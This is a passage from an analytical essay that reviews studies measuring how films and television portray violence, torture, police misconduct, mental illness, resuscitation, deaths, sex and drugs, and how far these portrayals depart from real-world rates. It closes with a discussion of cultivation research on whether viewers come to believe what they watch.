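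This method takes little work, but it measures what fans remember and choose to write down. The summaries came from the Internet Movie Database, and 39% covered films from the last five years of the period. Gent also left out horror, science fiction and war films to keep the violence comparable with real crime. The match therefore applies to fairly realistic thrillers, crime, action and adventure films, and perhaps mainly to recent ones.

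The gender imbalance was larger on television in the 1990s. According to *Portraying Power Dynamics*, 78% of the violent perpetrators in the National Television Violence Study were male and 9% were female. In Gerbner's results, male characters who killed usually outnumbered male characters who died by violence by about two to one. This is possible partly because the project tracked major characters, and many of their victims were presumably minor ones.

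### Mental illness in crime drama

The crime-drama sample comes from *Law & Disorder* (Parrott and Parrott, 2015), which also shows how television can create a misleading association between mental illness and violence. Two coders rated 983 characters in 65 randomly chosen episodes of series such as *CSI*, *Bones* and *Criminal Minds*. They counted a character as mentally ill only if someone in the episode, including the character, said so. Insults such as "crazy" didn't count without other clear evidence.

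Fifty-two characters, or 5%, had such a label. The results for them and for characters in general were:

| | Labelled mentally ill | Characters in general |
|---|---|---|
| Committed violence | 51% | 18% |
| Were victims of violence | 46% | 31% |
| Committed a crime | 60% | 19% |
| Were victims of a crime | 28% | 24% |

The difference in committing violence is large enough that it is probably real, even though the group had only 52 members. The difference in being a victim of violence is much less certain. Parrott and Parrott report a z-score of 1.97 with a probability below 0.01, but that score corresponds to a probability of about 0.05. The difference in being a victim of crime could easily be due to chance.

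The coders used a broad definition of violence that included verbal threats, punches thrown at a wall, and acts that characters only described. Twelve of the 52 labels were for alcohol or drug addiction and only five were for schizophrenia, so the results are weak evidence about any particular illness. Because the coders treated each episode separately, they could count a recurring character several times.

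The percentages imply that about one in seven violent characters was labeled mentally ill. Nearly one in five American adults has a mental illness in a given year, even without counting addiction, so people with mental illness are not over-represented among television's violent characters compared with their share of the population. Television mainly lacks nonviolent characters with a mental illness. Part of that shortage comes from the coding rule, under which a detective counts as healthy if nobody mentions their depression. But viewers get the same misleading sample when scripts mention an illness mainly when it explains a crime.

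Most people with a serious mental illness aren't violent, although they are more likely to be violent than other people, and drug or alcohol misuse raises that risk substantially. Parrott and Parrott cite Diefenbach's finding that mentally ill characters were 10 to 20 times as violent as mentally ill people in the American population. Parrott and Parrott also found exceptions, such as the neuroscientist hero of *Perception*, who has schizophrenia and is neither violent nor a criminal.

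Film has a similar pattern. Smith (2022) reports that 63% of the characters with a mental health condition in a sample of films from 2019 committed violence. But without the share for the other characters, we can't tell how much of this reflects the way films portray mental illness and how much reflects how violent films are in general.

### Newer measurements

Kunkel told the Senate in 2007 that later studies had found much the same as the National Television Violence Study. In popular evening dramas, however, the share of segments with violence rose from 22.4% in 2000 to 41.4% in 2011, then fell to 27.1% in 2018, according to *The association between the rise of gun violence in popular US primetime television dramas and homicides attributable to firearms*.

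Guns appeared in 21% of violent segments in 2000 and 33% in 2018, and the share of all segments with gun violence doubled, from 4.5% to 9.0%. These dramas were less violent in 2018 than in 2011, but a larger share of their violence involved guns.

The largest measurement of violence in film uses dialogue. Babak Fotouhi, Brad Bushman and colleagues searched the subtitles of 166,534 English-language films from 1970 to 2020 and published the results in JAMA Pediatrics. They counted verbs based on "kill" and "murder" as a share of all verbs, according to *Violent words in movies have tripled* in The Brighter Side of News. They left out passive constructions, negations and questions, according to the University of Pennsylvania, so they counted "she killed him" but not "he was killed by her" or "did she murder him?"

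*The words in movies are shifting and it's not good news* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the share of these verbs rose over the 50 years in all types of film, for both male and female characters. The increase was less steep outside crime films, according to ScienceBlog's *Movie violence has increased across all genres over past 50 years*. Because the share rose in every type of film, a growing number of crime films can't fully explain the increase.

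It is less clear that the films themselves became more violent. Ohio State University's *A rising trend of 'murderous verbs' in movies over 50 years* (2025) describes the result as an increase in murdering and killing in movies, but the researchers counted talk about killing. Their total can therefore include many verbs from a courtroom drama about a single death and none from a silent gunfight. Grammar alone also can't distinguish a murder confession from an idiom such as "my feet are killing me".

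Fotouhi regards the measure as conservative, because films probably contain more violence than the dialogue reveals. That is a good reason to think the measure understates violence in every year, but it doesn't show whether violence has increased. If characters in 2020 talk more openly about killings that a film from 1970 would have shown without comment, the verb count would rise even if the number of killings stayed the same. The subtitles may also come from a different mix of films in each decade. Counting violent acts in a smaller sample of films from each decade would help to separate these explanations.

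A language model trained on subtitles receives the words without the pictures, so the verb count is more relevant to it than a count of violent acts would be. The verb count still leaves out how a story judges the killing, since "I killed him, and I'd do it again" and "I killed him, and I'll never forgive myself" each add one to the total.

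## Torture and police misconduct by screen heroes

Audiences probably judge a hero who tortures a prisoner differently from a villain who does the same. One American study from 2020 covers torture in popular films, and another from the same year covers misconduct by police and prosecutors in crime series. Together they record who commits such acts, whether the acts work and how other characters respond.

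### Torture in popular films

Delehanty and Kearns (2020), in *Wait, There's Torture in Zootopia?*, coded the 20 highest-earning films in North American cinemas for each year from 2008 to 2017. Of these 200 films, 59.5% contained torture, with 284 torture scenes in total. *Django Unchained* had 14. Torture appeared in 74% of the R-rated films, but also in 45% of the PG films and in three of the seven films rated G (for all ages). In the torture scene in *Zootopia*, a crime boss's polar bears hold a henchman over icy water until he tells the heroine, a police officer, what she needs to know.

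Earlier research mostly studied works known for torture, such as *24*, a television series about the counter-terrorism agent Jack Bauer. American University's *Tortured Logic* counts more than 65 torture scenes in the first five seasons of *24*. But the series never ranked among the 20 most-watched network programmes in any season, so it is weak evidence of how much torture most viewers see.

Delehanty and Kearns define torture as severe physical or mental suffering that someone deliberately inflicts on a specific, unwilling victim who isn't fighting back and can't leave. The victim can be a talking animal or an alien. Pain that is merely part of a killing doesn't count. The United Nations convention against torture also requires that a public official be involved, so the 58% of the 284 scenes that had no official of any kind would not be torture under the treaty, though viewers may not care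 about the difference.

The two researchers coded the films themselves, knowing what they expected to find. They first tested their agreement on three films, found it was high (0.88 on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement), and divided up the rest. Afterwards, both reviewed every possible torture scene and left out the doubtful ones. Including those scenes didn't change the results.

In 187 scenes, the torturer wanted to get information from the victim or force them to do something, and succeeded 72.7% of the time. In 13.5% of these scenes the victim couldn't comply, for example because they didn't know the answer. If none of those scenes counted as successes, torture worked about 84% of the time on victims who could comply.

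Protagonists succeeded more often than antagonists. Delehanty and Kearns show the two rates only in a chart, but they report the gap as 0.31 standard deviations, which is enough to estimate them. For a yes-or-no outcome with an average of 72.7%, the gap is

$$0.31 \times \sqrt{0.727 \times 0.273} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 percentage points. That puts the success rates at roughly 81% for protagonists and 67% for antagonists. The evidence for a real difference is fairly weak. The reported p-value of 0.02 comes from a one-sided test, and the more usual two-sided test would give about 0.045. The calculation also treats scenes from the same film as independent.

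Protagonists and antagonists differ much more clearly in their reasons for torture. Protagonists were far more likely to torture someone to stop a specific threat to life, and less likely to do it purely as punishment. They were also less likely to torture women. But only 14% of all the scenes involved a specific threat to life, so the "ticking bomb" scenario that dominates public debate about torture is uncommon in popular films.

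### Torture in real interrogations

There is no real-life success rate to compare with the 72.7%, because researchers can't ethically run the experiment, as Kearns points out in a University of Alabama announcement. Kearns adds that some evidence links torture to false confessions and damaged investigations.

The best-known official inquiry is the US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report on the CIA's treatment of detainees after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Kearns and Young summarise it as concluding that torture was largely ineffective at producing intelligence that anyone could act on. The CIA disputed this. According to the committee, 7 of the 39 detainees who underwent the CIA's harshest techniques gave no intelligence while in CIA custody. This does not mean torture worked on the other 32, because some detainees gave information before any torture and some made things up under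 it.

Many professional interrogators also consider torture ineffective and often counterproductive, according to Delehanty and Kearns. So films very probably exaggerate how well torture works, but nobody can say by how much.

Films exaggerate how well torture works partly because they rarely have to deal with uncertainty about who knows what. Suppose interrogators hold ten suspects, two of whom know where a bomb is. Under torture, both tell the truth, and four of the others invent a location to stop the pain. The interrogators now have six answers, four of them false, and no easy way to tell which. A screenwriter can avoid this problem by having the interrogators torture a suspect who knows the location. Delehanty and Kearns mention the case of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, whom the CIA reportedly waterboarded at least 183 times although he probably knew of no specific upcoming attack.

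The codebook counts a scene as a success if the victim gives the information the torturer wants or does what the torturer demands, but it has no separate entry for whether the same hero could have got the answer by asking. A success rate of 72.7% would make torture look like the worse method if ordinary questioning in films works 90% of the time, but necessary if questioning works 30% of the time. Coding the other interrogations in the same 200 films would show which is the case.

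A high success rate for torture in films also doesn't establish that films make viewers more favourable to it. Kearns and Young found that a clip of torture working in *24* raised support for torture, while a clip of it failing didn't lower support. But *The Fast & The Furious...Torturous?* (Kearns and Delehanty, 2021) found no change in support among American adults who watched torture scenes from popular films, even though they recognised the scenes as torture.

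### Misconduct by screen police

Color of Change's *Normalizing Injustice* (2020) covers 26 American crime series from the 2017–18 season, including *Blue Bloods*, *Law & Order: Special Victims Unit* and *Narcos*. Coders watched a random 70–80% of each series, 353 episodes in total. They looked for 23 kinds of wrongful action by police officers, prosecutors, judges and others who work in criminal justice, and found 453 instances, or about 1.3 per episode. Coercion and intimidation made up 28% of them, violence and abuse 20%, and lying and tampering 19%.

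In 18 of the series, characters coded as "good guys" committed more of these acts than "bad guys" did, by an average of 8 to 1. The ratio was 36 to 1 in *Blue Bloods* and 34 to 1 in *Lethal Weapon*.

Consequences were very rare:

| Outcome across all 353 episodes | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrongful acts | 453 |
| Acts that anyone investigated | 13 |
| Characters charged with a crime | 6 |
| Characters suspended | 4 (3 with pay) |
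| Characters convicted | 1 |

The report lists the 13 investigated acts as 3.7% of the total, but 13 out of 453 is 2.9%. Dividing 13 by the number of episodes gives 3.7%.

Other characters rarely condemned wrongful acts either. Coders recorded 167 cases of a character acknowledging a wrongful act, and many of those characters encouraged or excused it. In one episode of *Lethal Weapon*, a detective admits he paid hackers to spy on a suspect and says he is ready to face the consequences. His partner replies that he has already done about seven illegal things that morning, and they go back to the case.

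### How far to trust the count

Color of Change, a racial justice advocacy group, argues in its report for changes in how television companies hire writers and portray the police. The Norman Lear Center at the University of Southern California chose and coded the episodes, and Color of Change analysed the results. Dividing the work this way offers some protection against biased coding, but less against bias in choosing what to count and which numbers to present first.

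Seventeen students did the coding after practising on a sample episode over three weeks. The report's description of their work doesn't include a measure of how closely they agreed. This omission matters little for counting characters who are charged or suspended, because those events are easy to see on screen, but it matters more for judging whether a character is a good guy or whether a remark acknowledges that something was wrong.

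The definition of a wrongful act is also broad. Color of Change describes these acts as behaviour that the authorities would officially admit they shouldn't engage in. Yet the list includes questioning a suspect without a lawyer present, which American police may do if the suspect waives the right to one, and knowingly lying to a suspect, which is generally legal in the United States. Color of Change found that when a suspect was questioned without a lawyer, nobody objected to it or even acknowledged it in 93% of cases. In some of those cases, the characters may have had no reason to object.

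The finding about investigations holds despite this problem. If half of the 453 acts were lawful and all 13 investigations concerned the other half, the share of wrongful acts that led to an investigation would rise only to about 6%.

The ratio of 8 to 1 is much less secure. It leaves out *Seven Seconds*, *Goliath* and *Orange Is the New Black*, the three series in which bad guys committed more of the wrongful acts, so it isn't an average for the genre. It also doesn't account for how many good and bad characters there are. In a series with nine good officers for every corrupt one, a ratio of 8 to 1 would mean that the average good officer committed slightly fewer wrongful acts than the average corrupt one. Most crime series are about officers the audience is supposed to like, so good guys would commit most of the misconduct even if they misbehaved no more often than anyone else.

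The good-guy label also depends on how the episode presents the character's conduct. Coders gave it to characters who helped others or their community and who remained good guys throughout the episode. An officer who beats a suspect and then rescues a child could qualify. If the episode had treated the beating as proof of corruption, coders would more likely have labelled the same officer a bad guy. The ratio therefore partly reflects how series treat misconduct, as well as who commits it. It is useful as a measure of framing, but not as evidence that heroes behave worse than villains.

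*Seven Seconds*, a series about police officers who cover up what one of them has done, has a large effect on the totals. It averaged 11 more wrongful acts than acknowledgements per episode, and with seven or eight of its ten episodes in the sample, it must have supplied at least a sixth of all the wrongful acts. It also had four of the eight characters who faced an investigation, so accountability was even rarer in the other series than in the sample as a whole. Color of Change praises the series as an exception and discloses that it advised on its development.

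In its report, Color of Change criticises NBC series for showing misconduct and excusing it, and CBS series for showing too little. It anticipates the fair complaint that no script would pass, and answers that the important thing is to acknowledge misconduct. A series can show an illegal search if somebody treats it as wrong, and a series without illegal searches can still mention that they happen.

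This is a reasonable standard for endorsement, but it doesn't establish whether the series show misconduct at a realistic rate. Nobody knows how many wrongful acts real police commit per case, so we can't calculate a representation ratio for the 453 acts. The low rate of investigation may also be realistic, since Color of Change itself argues that real officers seldom face consequences. A series in which officers never face consequences could be accurate about how often they escape punishment and still suggest that they deserve to escape it.

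### Solved cases and the appearance of success

Police procedurals usually end with the detective catching the culprit, but real investigations often don't. According to the FBI, American police cleared 61% of murders and 46% of violent crimes overall in 2019. A crime counts as cleared when the police arrest and charge someone and hand the case over for prosecution, or when something beyond their control, such as the suspect's death, prevents an arrest. Clearance doesn't require a conviction, so the share of cases that end in one is lower still.

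Comparing the clearance rate in a murder series with the real rate for all crimes would make the series seem more unrealistic than it is, because police clear murders more often than most other crimes. Murder was the main crime 60% of the time in the series that Color of Change studied.

A high success rate on screen also makes any method look good. If the detective in a series solves 100 out of 100 murders and searches a home illegally in 40 of those cases, every illegal search is part of a successful investigation. So is every lawful interview, and the other 60 cases show that the detective can solve murders without an illegal search. But an episode with an illegal search shows only a break-in followed by an arrest. To determine whether a series presents rule-breaking as effective, researchers would have to compare cases with and without it, or record whether the illegal step produced the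 decisive clue.

### Justification and reward

Whether a story justifies an act and whether it rewards the act are separate questions. *Portraying Power Dynamics* describes a scheme that treats them separately, used by the communication researcher W. James Potter and colleagues. They distinguish "replication", how closely aggression on television matches aggression in the real world, from "contextualized reality", how a programme presents it. For the second, they code intention, motive, reward, consequences, humour and realism.

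A single code for approval would hide cases in which a story justifies an act without rewarding it, or rewards it without justifying it. For example, a detective might beat a kidnapper to save a child and then lose her job, while a thief might rob a bank out of greed and retire to a beach. *Media Exposure's Impact on Latitude of Moral Sanction for Violent Reprisal* (Lachlan, 2003) cites several experiments in which people became more likely to behave aggressively after seeing violence presented as justified. That is a good reason to code justification even when the violence brings no reward.

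In a thesis, Hwang applied this kind of coding to the good characters in the National Television Violence Study, calling them prosocial perpetrators. They committed less violence than other perpetrators, and programmes usually showed their violence as justified.

The split between heroes and villains varies a great deal by genre and type of act. Heroes committed less of the violence than villains on 1990s television, but more violence per hour than villains in the superhero films of 2015 and 2016. In the torture scenes, 61% of the torturers were antagonists and 35% were protagonists. Sympathetic characters commit most of the police misconduct on screen, largely because most screen police are sympathetic.

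### Whether villains and endings condemn wrongdoing

The lesson of many stories seems to be the opposite of what these counts suggest. In the usual pattern, as Delehanty and Kearns describe it, heroes win because they hold to values the audience shares, and villains lose because they reject them. On this reading, a film in which a villain tortures the hero is against torture, because the audience learns from the villain's cruelty whom to oppose, and the villain's defeat confirms it.

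The torture figures partly support this view. Most of the torturers were antagonists, and about half of the victims were protagonists. Delehanty and Kearns coded each scene separately, so one in which a villain tortures the hero for a password and gets it counts as successful torture even if the villain later dies. Their codebook records whether the victim escapes or is rescued, but not what eventually happens to the torturer. Their statistics imply that protagonists tortured for information or compliance in about 70 scenes. At a success rate of 81%, only about a fifth of the 284 scenes showed a protagonist using torture successfully. Those scenes most plausibly present torture as acceptable, and they are much rarer than the headline figures suggest.

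Coding of whole plots supports the other half of the argument less well. The National Television Violence Study, which coded whole programmes, found that 62% of bad characters were punished but only 15% of good ones. This suggests that villains are often condemned by the end, while heroes rarely are.

The share of wrongdoing punished by the end of a story therefore depends on who commits it. In the torture scenes, antagonists outnumber protagonists by about 61 to 35, so those two punishment rates would lead to punishment in about 45% of cases. With eight wrongful acts by good characters for every one by a bad character, as in the 18 crime series, the figure would be about 20%. These are only rough illustrations because the numbers come from different samples, but they show how most of a genre's villains can be punished while most of its wrongdoing is not.

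The opposing reading is therefore strongest for acts that mainly villains commit, such as torture for revenge. It is weak for illegal searches, threats and beatings by detectives, because the ending of a crime drama usually proves the detective right. An audience, or a machine trained to learn norms from plots, could conclude from such endings that which side someone is on matters more than what they do.

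Studies of screen violence differ on whether remorse counts as punishment. Coders for the National Television Violence Study counted a perpetrator's regret as a punishment, while Color of Change complains that series often present an officer's guilt as punishment enough. If an officer beats a suspect and later weeps over it, the National Television Violence Study would record a punishment, and Color of Change would record a lack of accountability.

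A hero can also suffer for an act that the story presents as right. In 2007 former president Bill Clinton observed that in *24*, things go wrong when the president approves something, but seem to go better when Bauer acts alone and is "prepared to live with the consequences". Clinton was arguing that the law should not permit torture even if some agents might resort to it. Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia took the show as support for a more lenient view and doubted that any jury would convict Bauer. Coding the show for punishment would record what Bauer suffers but miss the possibility that his willingness to suffer makes the torture look honourable.

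## Resuscitation, death and risky behaviour in drama

Researchers can compare medical dramas and soap operas with real life more directly than they can thrillers. Hospitals record how often resuscitation works, and statistics offices record how many people die at each age, but nobody knows how often torture works in real interrogations.

### Resuscitation in medical dramas

In cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), rescuers press rhythmically on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped (a cardiac arrest) to keep blood moving, and may give electric shocks. *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation on Television* (Diem, Lantos and Tulsky, 1996) found 60 cases of CPR in 97 episodes of three American series. Two were the hospital dramas *ER* and *Chicago Hope*, and the third, *Rescue 911*, re-enacted real rescues.

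Of the 60 patients, 46 (77%) survived the arrest itself. (The abstract gives 75%, apparently because it counts one *ER* patient differently.) The highest rate in the medical literature at the time was 40%. Diem and colleagues also report that 67% of the patients seemed to survive until they left hospital. Real rates ranged from 2% to 30% for arrests outside hospital and from 6.5% to 15% for arrests inside.

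The 67% includes 18 *ER* patients whose later fate the series never mentions, because Diem and colleagues generously assume that all of them lived. Only 22 patients, or 37%, clearly left hospital alive, and 18 of those 22 were in *Rescue 911*, a programme about successful rescues. In the two fictional dramas, only 4 of 42 patients definitely went home. If the initial survivors in *ER* had done as well as those in *Chicago Hope*, where four out of seven went home, the figure for the two dramas would be 38%, which is above the best real figure but far below 67%.

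Television patients also differ from real ones. Children, teenagers and young adults made up 65% of them, and only 28% of the cardiac arrests began with a heart problem, compared with 75–95% in real life. Many of the others followed gunshots, near-drownings or car accidents, and two followed lightning strikes.

The American Heart Association (2025) reports that 23.6% of adults and 45.2% of children survive a cardiac arrest in hospital. At those rates, about 33% of the 60 television patients, 26 of whom were children or teenagers, would be expected to survive. A realistic figure would be lower, because 36 of the 60 arrests happened outside hospital, where far fewer people survive.

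The three series largely leave out lasting harm, much as television violence does. Only one survivor had an obvious disability, a speech problem, and he still became a motivational speaker. CARES (2026), an American registry of cardiac arrests outside hospital, recorded 14,768 people who left hospital alive in 2025, and about a fifth of them did not have good or moderate brain function.

### After the pulse returns

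Critics have praised *The Pitt*, a recent American hospital drama, for its realism. *Evaluating cardiopulmonary resuscitation in “The Pitt”* (Kulyk, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 30 episodes, in which 16 patients received resuscitation. Nine regained a pulse, and six of the 13 whose outcome is known (46%) left hospital alive. Most of the cardiac arrests had medical causes, as in real life, but the actors gave chest compressions at the right speed in only 3 of the 16 cases.

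Kulyk and colleagues also list results from earlier studies. The table below adds results from *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Chinese TV dramas* (Zhou and Feng, 2026) and uses all patients as the denominator throughout. Some patients' fates are unknown, so the last column gives minimum figures for the dramas.

| Setting | Patients | Pulse returned | Known to have left hospital alive |
|---|---|---|---|
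| *ER*, *Chicago Hope*, *Rescue 911* | 60 | 77% | 37% |
| *Casualty*, *Holby City*, *Grey's Anatomy*, *ER* | 70 | 46% | not given |
| *ER*, later study | 136 | 38% | 5% |
| *Star Trek* | 96 | 12% | not given |
| *Grey's Anatomy*, *House* | 46 | 70% | 50% |
| *The Pitt* | 16 | 56% | 38% |
| Four Chinese dramas | 39 | 51% | 18% |
| Real arrests in American hospitals | 235,560 | 71% | 22% |
| Real American arrests outside hospital, 2025 | 140,427 | 23% | 10.5% |

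By the standard of American hospitals today, most of these dramas don't exaggerate how often the pulse returns. *Star Trek* greatly understates it, even allowing for the 44% of its arrests that happened away from the spaceship, which Kulyk and colleagues treat as a hospital. (Definitions vary. Diem and colleagues describe short-term success as an hour with a pulse, while Kulyk and colleagues require 20 minutes.)

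In American hospitals, only 31% of patients whose pulse returns during resuscitation leave alive, compared with 72% in *Grey's Anatomy* and *House* and at least 67% in *The Pitt*. A viewer of these series could have a fair idea of how often doctors restart a heart and still greatly overestimate how often the patient leaves the hospital alive.

Confusing the two outcomes can also mislead researchers. Zhou and Feng report long-term survival of 35%, but that is 7 of the 20 patients who initially survived. As a share of all 39 patients, it is 18%, which is within the 9.1% to 20.1% range they cite for real Chinese hospitals. The fate of another eight patients is unknown, so the on-screen rate could be as high as 38%, but the data don't establish that these dramas exaggerate long-term survival.

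Some of the optimism comes from the choice of patients. In *The Pitt*, 9 of 17 arrests (including one in a training exercise) began with a heart rhythm that an electric shock can correct, compared with 18.5% of arrests in the CARES data. Among real patients who had such a rhythm and collapsed in front of a bystander, 33% left hospital alive, three times the overall rate. A script that favours these patients because shocks are dramatic could give each patient realistic odds and still show too many survivors.

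Dramas also misrepresent where cardiac arrests happen. UPMC (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's medical centre, describes a study of 169 American television episodes in which 80% of the people who received CPR from bystanders were in public and 20% were at home. In reality, about 80% of cardiac arrests outside hospital happen at home. That gives a representation ratio of 4 for public places and 0.25 for homes.

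### Deaths in soap operas

Soap operas run for decades, which is long enough for researchers to calculate a death rate for their characters. *Death rates of characters in soap operas on British television* (Crayford, Hooper and Evans, 1997) does this for *EastEnders* and *Coronation Street* from 1985 to mid-1997. The paper appeared in the Christmas issue of the British Medical Journal and its tone is facetious, but its method is standard.

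A simple death rate would mislead because soap characters are younger than the population. The standardised mortality ratio, or SMR, compares the deaths that occurred with the number expected in a group of the same ages:

$$\text{SMR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{observed deaths}}{\sum_a n_a m_a}$$

Here $n_a$ is the total number of years that characters spent at age $a$, and $m_a$ is the national death rate at that age. An SMR of 100 means that characters die as often as other people of their age.

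Suppose a soap opera has 40 characters in their thirties and 10 in their seventies for ten years, and national death rates at those ages are 1 and 30 per 1,000 a year. We would expect 0.4 deaths in the younger group over 400 person-years and 3 in the older group over 100 person-years, for a total of 3.4. If 17 characters die, the standardised mortality ratio (SMR) is 100 × 17/3.4, or 500.

*EastEnders* had 17 deaths and a standardised mortality ratio (SMR) of 771, where 100 is the expected rate, so a cast of ordinary people would have had just over two deaths. *Coronation Street* had an SMR of 353 and, according to *The Independent*, 14 deaths, which implies that about four were expected.

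Crayford and colleagues joke that a role in *EastEnders* is more dangerous than driving in Formula One, for which the SMR was 581. But with so few deaths, the 95% confidence interval for *EastEnders* runs from 415 to 1,127, so the ranking could easily be wrong. The character list came from websites, and if these left out minor characters who lived quietly and moved away, the SMR is too high. Crayford and colleagues mention an error in the other direction. Some characters left because somebody was threatening their lives, and the calculation treats them as being at no special risk.

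In four British soap operas, 64% of deaths had external causes such as murder, accidents and suicide, 20 times the 3.2% share among all British deaths. Much of this gap is due to age, because most real deaths are of old people, who mainly die of illness. If real deaths occurred at the same ages as the soap characters' deaths, about 24% would have external causes, and the ratio would fall to 2.7.

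If those shares also hold for *EastEnders* alone, its characters died of external causes about 21 times as often as expected, and of illness three to four times as often.

*The Archers*, a BBC radio serial about a farming village, contains a different error. According to Medical Xpress' *It could be dangerous living in Ambridge* (2011), its characters' overall death rate is slightly below the national average, but their risk of a traumatic death is far above it. Illness must therefore kill too few of them.

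### Deaths in children's films

A film may cover an afternoon or a lifetime, so researchers can't usually calculate a standardised mortality ratio (SMR) for its characters. In *CARTOONS KILL*, Colman, Kingsbury and colleagues (2014) instead measured how many minutes pass before an important character dies on screen. They compared 45 of the highest-earning animated children's films, from *Snow White* to *Frozen*, with 90 successful adult dramas from the same years. They counted the main characters, their friends and families, and the chief villain as important.

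Two thirds of the animated films had such a death, compared with half of the dramas. The hazard ratio, adjusted for running time, was 2.52, meaning that at any given moment, if no important character had died yet, a first death was about two and a half times as likely in an animated film as in a drama. The ratio doesn't compare the total number of deaths, because Colman and colleagues counted only the first in each film. A war film with forty deaths counts the same as a family drama with one.

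The choice of adult films also affects the result. Colman and colleagues excluded dramas that the Internet Movie Database also labels as action or adventure, reasoning that children watch those too. This probably removed many of the deadliest adult films. The study supports the claim that children's animation isn't a gentle alternative to adult drama, but it doesn't show that children's animation is deadlier than adult films in general.

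The hazard ratio for murder was 2.78 (confidence interval 1.02 to 7.58), so the size of that difference is very uncertain. The hazard ratio for the death of a parent was 5.76 (0.98 to 33.9). Part of this second difference arises because children's films have more child heroes, whose parents are more likely to be in the story.

Unlike these ratios, the causes of death allow a rough comparison of films with life. Animal attacks and falls were common in the animated films, while the dramas had more gunshots, car crashes and illnesses. *Loss of a Parent in Disney and Pixar Films* lists parents shot by hunters, killed by wild animals or murdered by villains, but none who dies of a named illness. As in newspapers, the diseases that kill most people rarely appear.

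### Sex and drugs in popular films

*Sex and drugs in popular movies* (Gunasekera, Chapman and Campbell, 2005) examined 87 of the 200 most successful films of all time. It excluded animated films, films rated G or PG, and films released or set before 1983, which it took as the start of the HIV era. Of the 87 films, 28 contained sex, in a total of 53 scenes. One scene suggested that the characters used a condom, and no film mentioned any other form of birth control. None showed an unwanted pregnancy or a sexually transmitted infection.

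The presence of a condom in only one of the 53 scenes is stronger evidence of distortion than the lack of consequences. Suppose that one act of unprotected sex leads to pregnancy 3% of the time. Then 53 acts would lead to 1.6 pregnancies on average, with a 20% chance of none. Many plots also end before anyone could know about a pregnancy. But if real couples used condoms even a quarter of the time, an accurate portrayal would include them in about 13 of the 53 scenes. Still, when a film cuts away from the bedroom, the characters may have used a condom off screen.

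Cannabis appeared in 8% of the films and other non-injected illegal drugs in 7%, compared with 32% for drunkenness and 68% for smoking. According to CBS News' *Study*, 52% of the cannabis scenes were positive and 48% neutral, with no negative consequences. Adam Smith, a writer for the film magazine *Empire*, told CBS News that "Hollywood doesn't depict anything with any of its consequences." Gunasekera and colleagues don't compare these figures with how often people use drugs or are harmed by them, so the figures are better evidence of how films present drug use than of whether films exaggerate it.

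USC Annenberg's *What's scarier than Halloween*, a study of the 100 most popular films of 2023, partly confirms the 2005 results. Seven films showed or mentioned contraception, and only one portrayal involved two characters dealing with it before sex. But 36 films showed, implied or mentioned a pregnancy. This only partly revises the picture of sex without consequences, because the count includes wanted pregnancies and 80% of the pregnant characters were in committed relationships.

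Follows, in *Why is sex in movies declining*, estimates that sexual content in the 250 top-earning films of each year fell by almost 40% between 2000 and 2023, with no similar fall for drugs. The 2005 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much sex current films contain.

Pregnant characters in the 2023 films face unusual dangers. Of the 53 characters who experienced a pregnancy, five died through violence, disasters, accidents or suicide. Miscarriage is a common outcome of real pregnancies, but the films included only one, which was caused by an explosion.

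### Errors in both directions

Soap operas can exaggerate both death and survival. *Epidemiology and prognosis of coma in daytime television dramas*, by Casarett, Fishman and colleagues, followed 64 characters in nine American soap operas who were unconscious for at least a day. Of these, 89% recovered fully and 8% died, a far better result than real coma patients can expect. The high death rates were found in different programmes, British soap operas, but the two findings are compatible because writers can kill off characters they no longer need and keep others in a coma until they need them.

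No single correction factor could fix both errors. Halving survival rates would roughly correct *Grey's Anatomy* and *House*, which show about twice the real share of resuscitated patients leaving hospital alive, but it would lower the *Star Trek* figure, already too low at 12%, to 6%. Dividing the deaths in *EastEnders* by 7.7 would give about the right total, but far too many of the remaining deaths would still be violent. The same division would make the death rate in *The Archers* far too low.

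## Whether viewers come to believe what they watch

People who watch a lot of television see far more murders, arrests and resuscitations than they ever witness in person. They may come to think such events are common, or they may treat what they watch as entertainment and judge the world by other evidence. Researchers have argued about this since the 1970s.

### The cultivation hypothesis

Gerbner and colleagues counted violence for the Violence Profiles partly to test their cultivation hypothesis, which is that heavy viewing moves people's beliefs about the world towards what television shows. According to Museum.tv's *Audience Research*, this influence is supposed to come from the most stable and repetitive patterns across programmes, so one unusually violent film should make little difference.

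Researchers usually use surveys to test whether viewers come to believe what they watch. They ask people how much television they watch, then ask questions that have a "television answer", meaning one closer to what television shows than to real life. They compare how many heavy and light viewers give that answer. For example, the textbook site A First Look reports that heavy viewers think 5% of society is involved in law enforcement, while light viewers think 1% is. Heavy viewers were also more likely to say they would be afraid to walk alone at night in their neighbourhood, and that other people couldn't be trusted. Gerbner and colleagues named this outlook "mean world syndrome".

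The first question measures an estimate of how often something happens, the second a feeling, and the third a judgement of other people's character. Television could affect one of these without affecting the others.

*Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021), the most recent large meta-analysis, combines 3,842 results from 406 independent samples. The average correlation between watching television and giving answers that match what television shows is 0.107, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

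A correlation of 0.107 is small. If viewing and beliefs both follow a bell curve, about 53% of the heavier-viewing half of the population will hold more television-like beliefs than the typical person, compared with about 47% of the lighter-viewing half. Viewing accounts for about 1% of the variation in beliefs (0.107 squared). A shift of this size could matter across a whole country, but you can predict almost nothing about a person's beliefs from how much television they watch.

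The average correlation has been stable over time. Morgan and Shanahan's meta-analysis of the first 20 years of research found an average of 0.09. However, Hermann and colleagues found larger effects in smaller samples. This often happens when small studies that find no effect go unpublished, so the true average may be somewhat lower. Michael Morgan, who worked on both meta-analyses, also co-wrote work with Gerbner, though a correlation of 0.1 is only weak support for the theory.

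### Other explanations for the correlation

A correlation this small could easily come from something that affects both viewing and beliefs. If a third factor is the only link between them, the correlation it produces is

$$r_{\text{viewing, belief}} = r_{\text{viewing, factor}} \times r_{\text{factor, belief}}$$

The average cultivation effect is a correlation of about 0.11 between how much television people watch and what they believe. A third factor that correlates at 0.33 with both would produce that correlation even if television changed nobody's beliefs.

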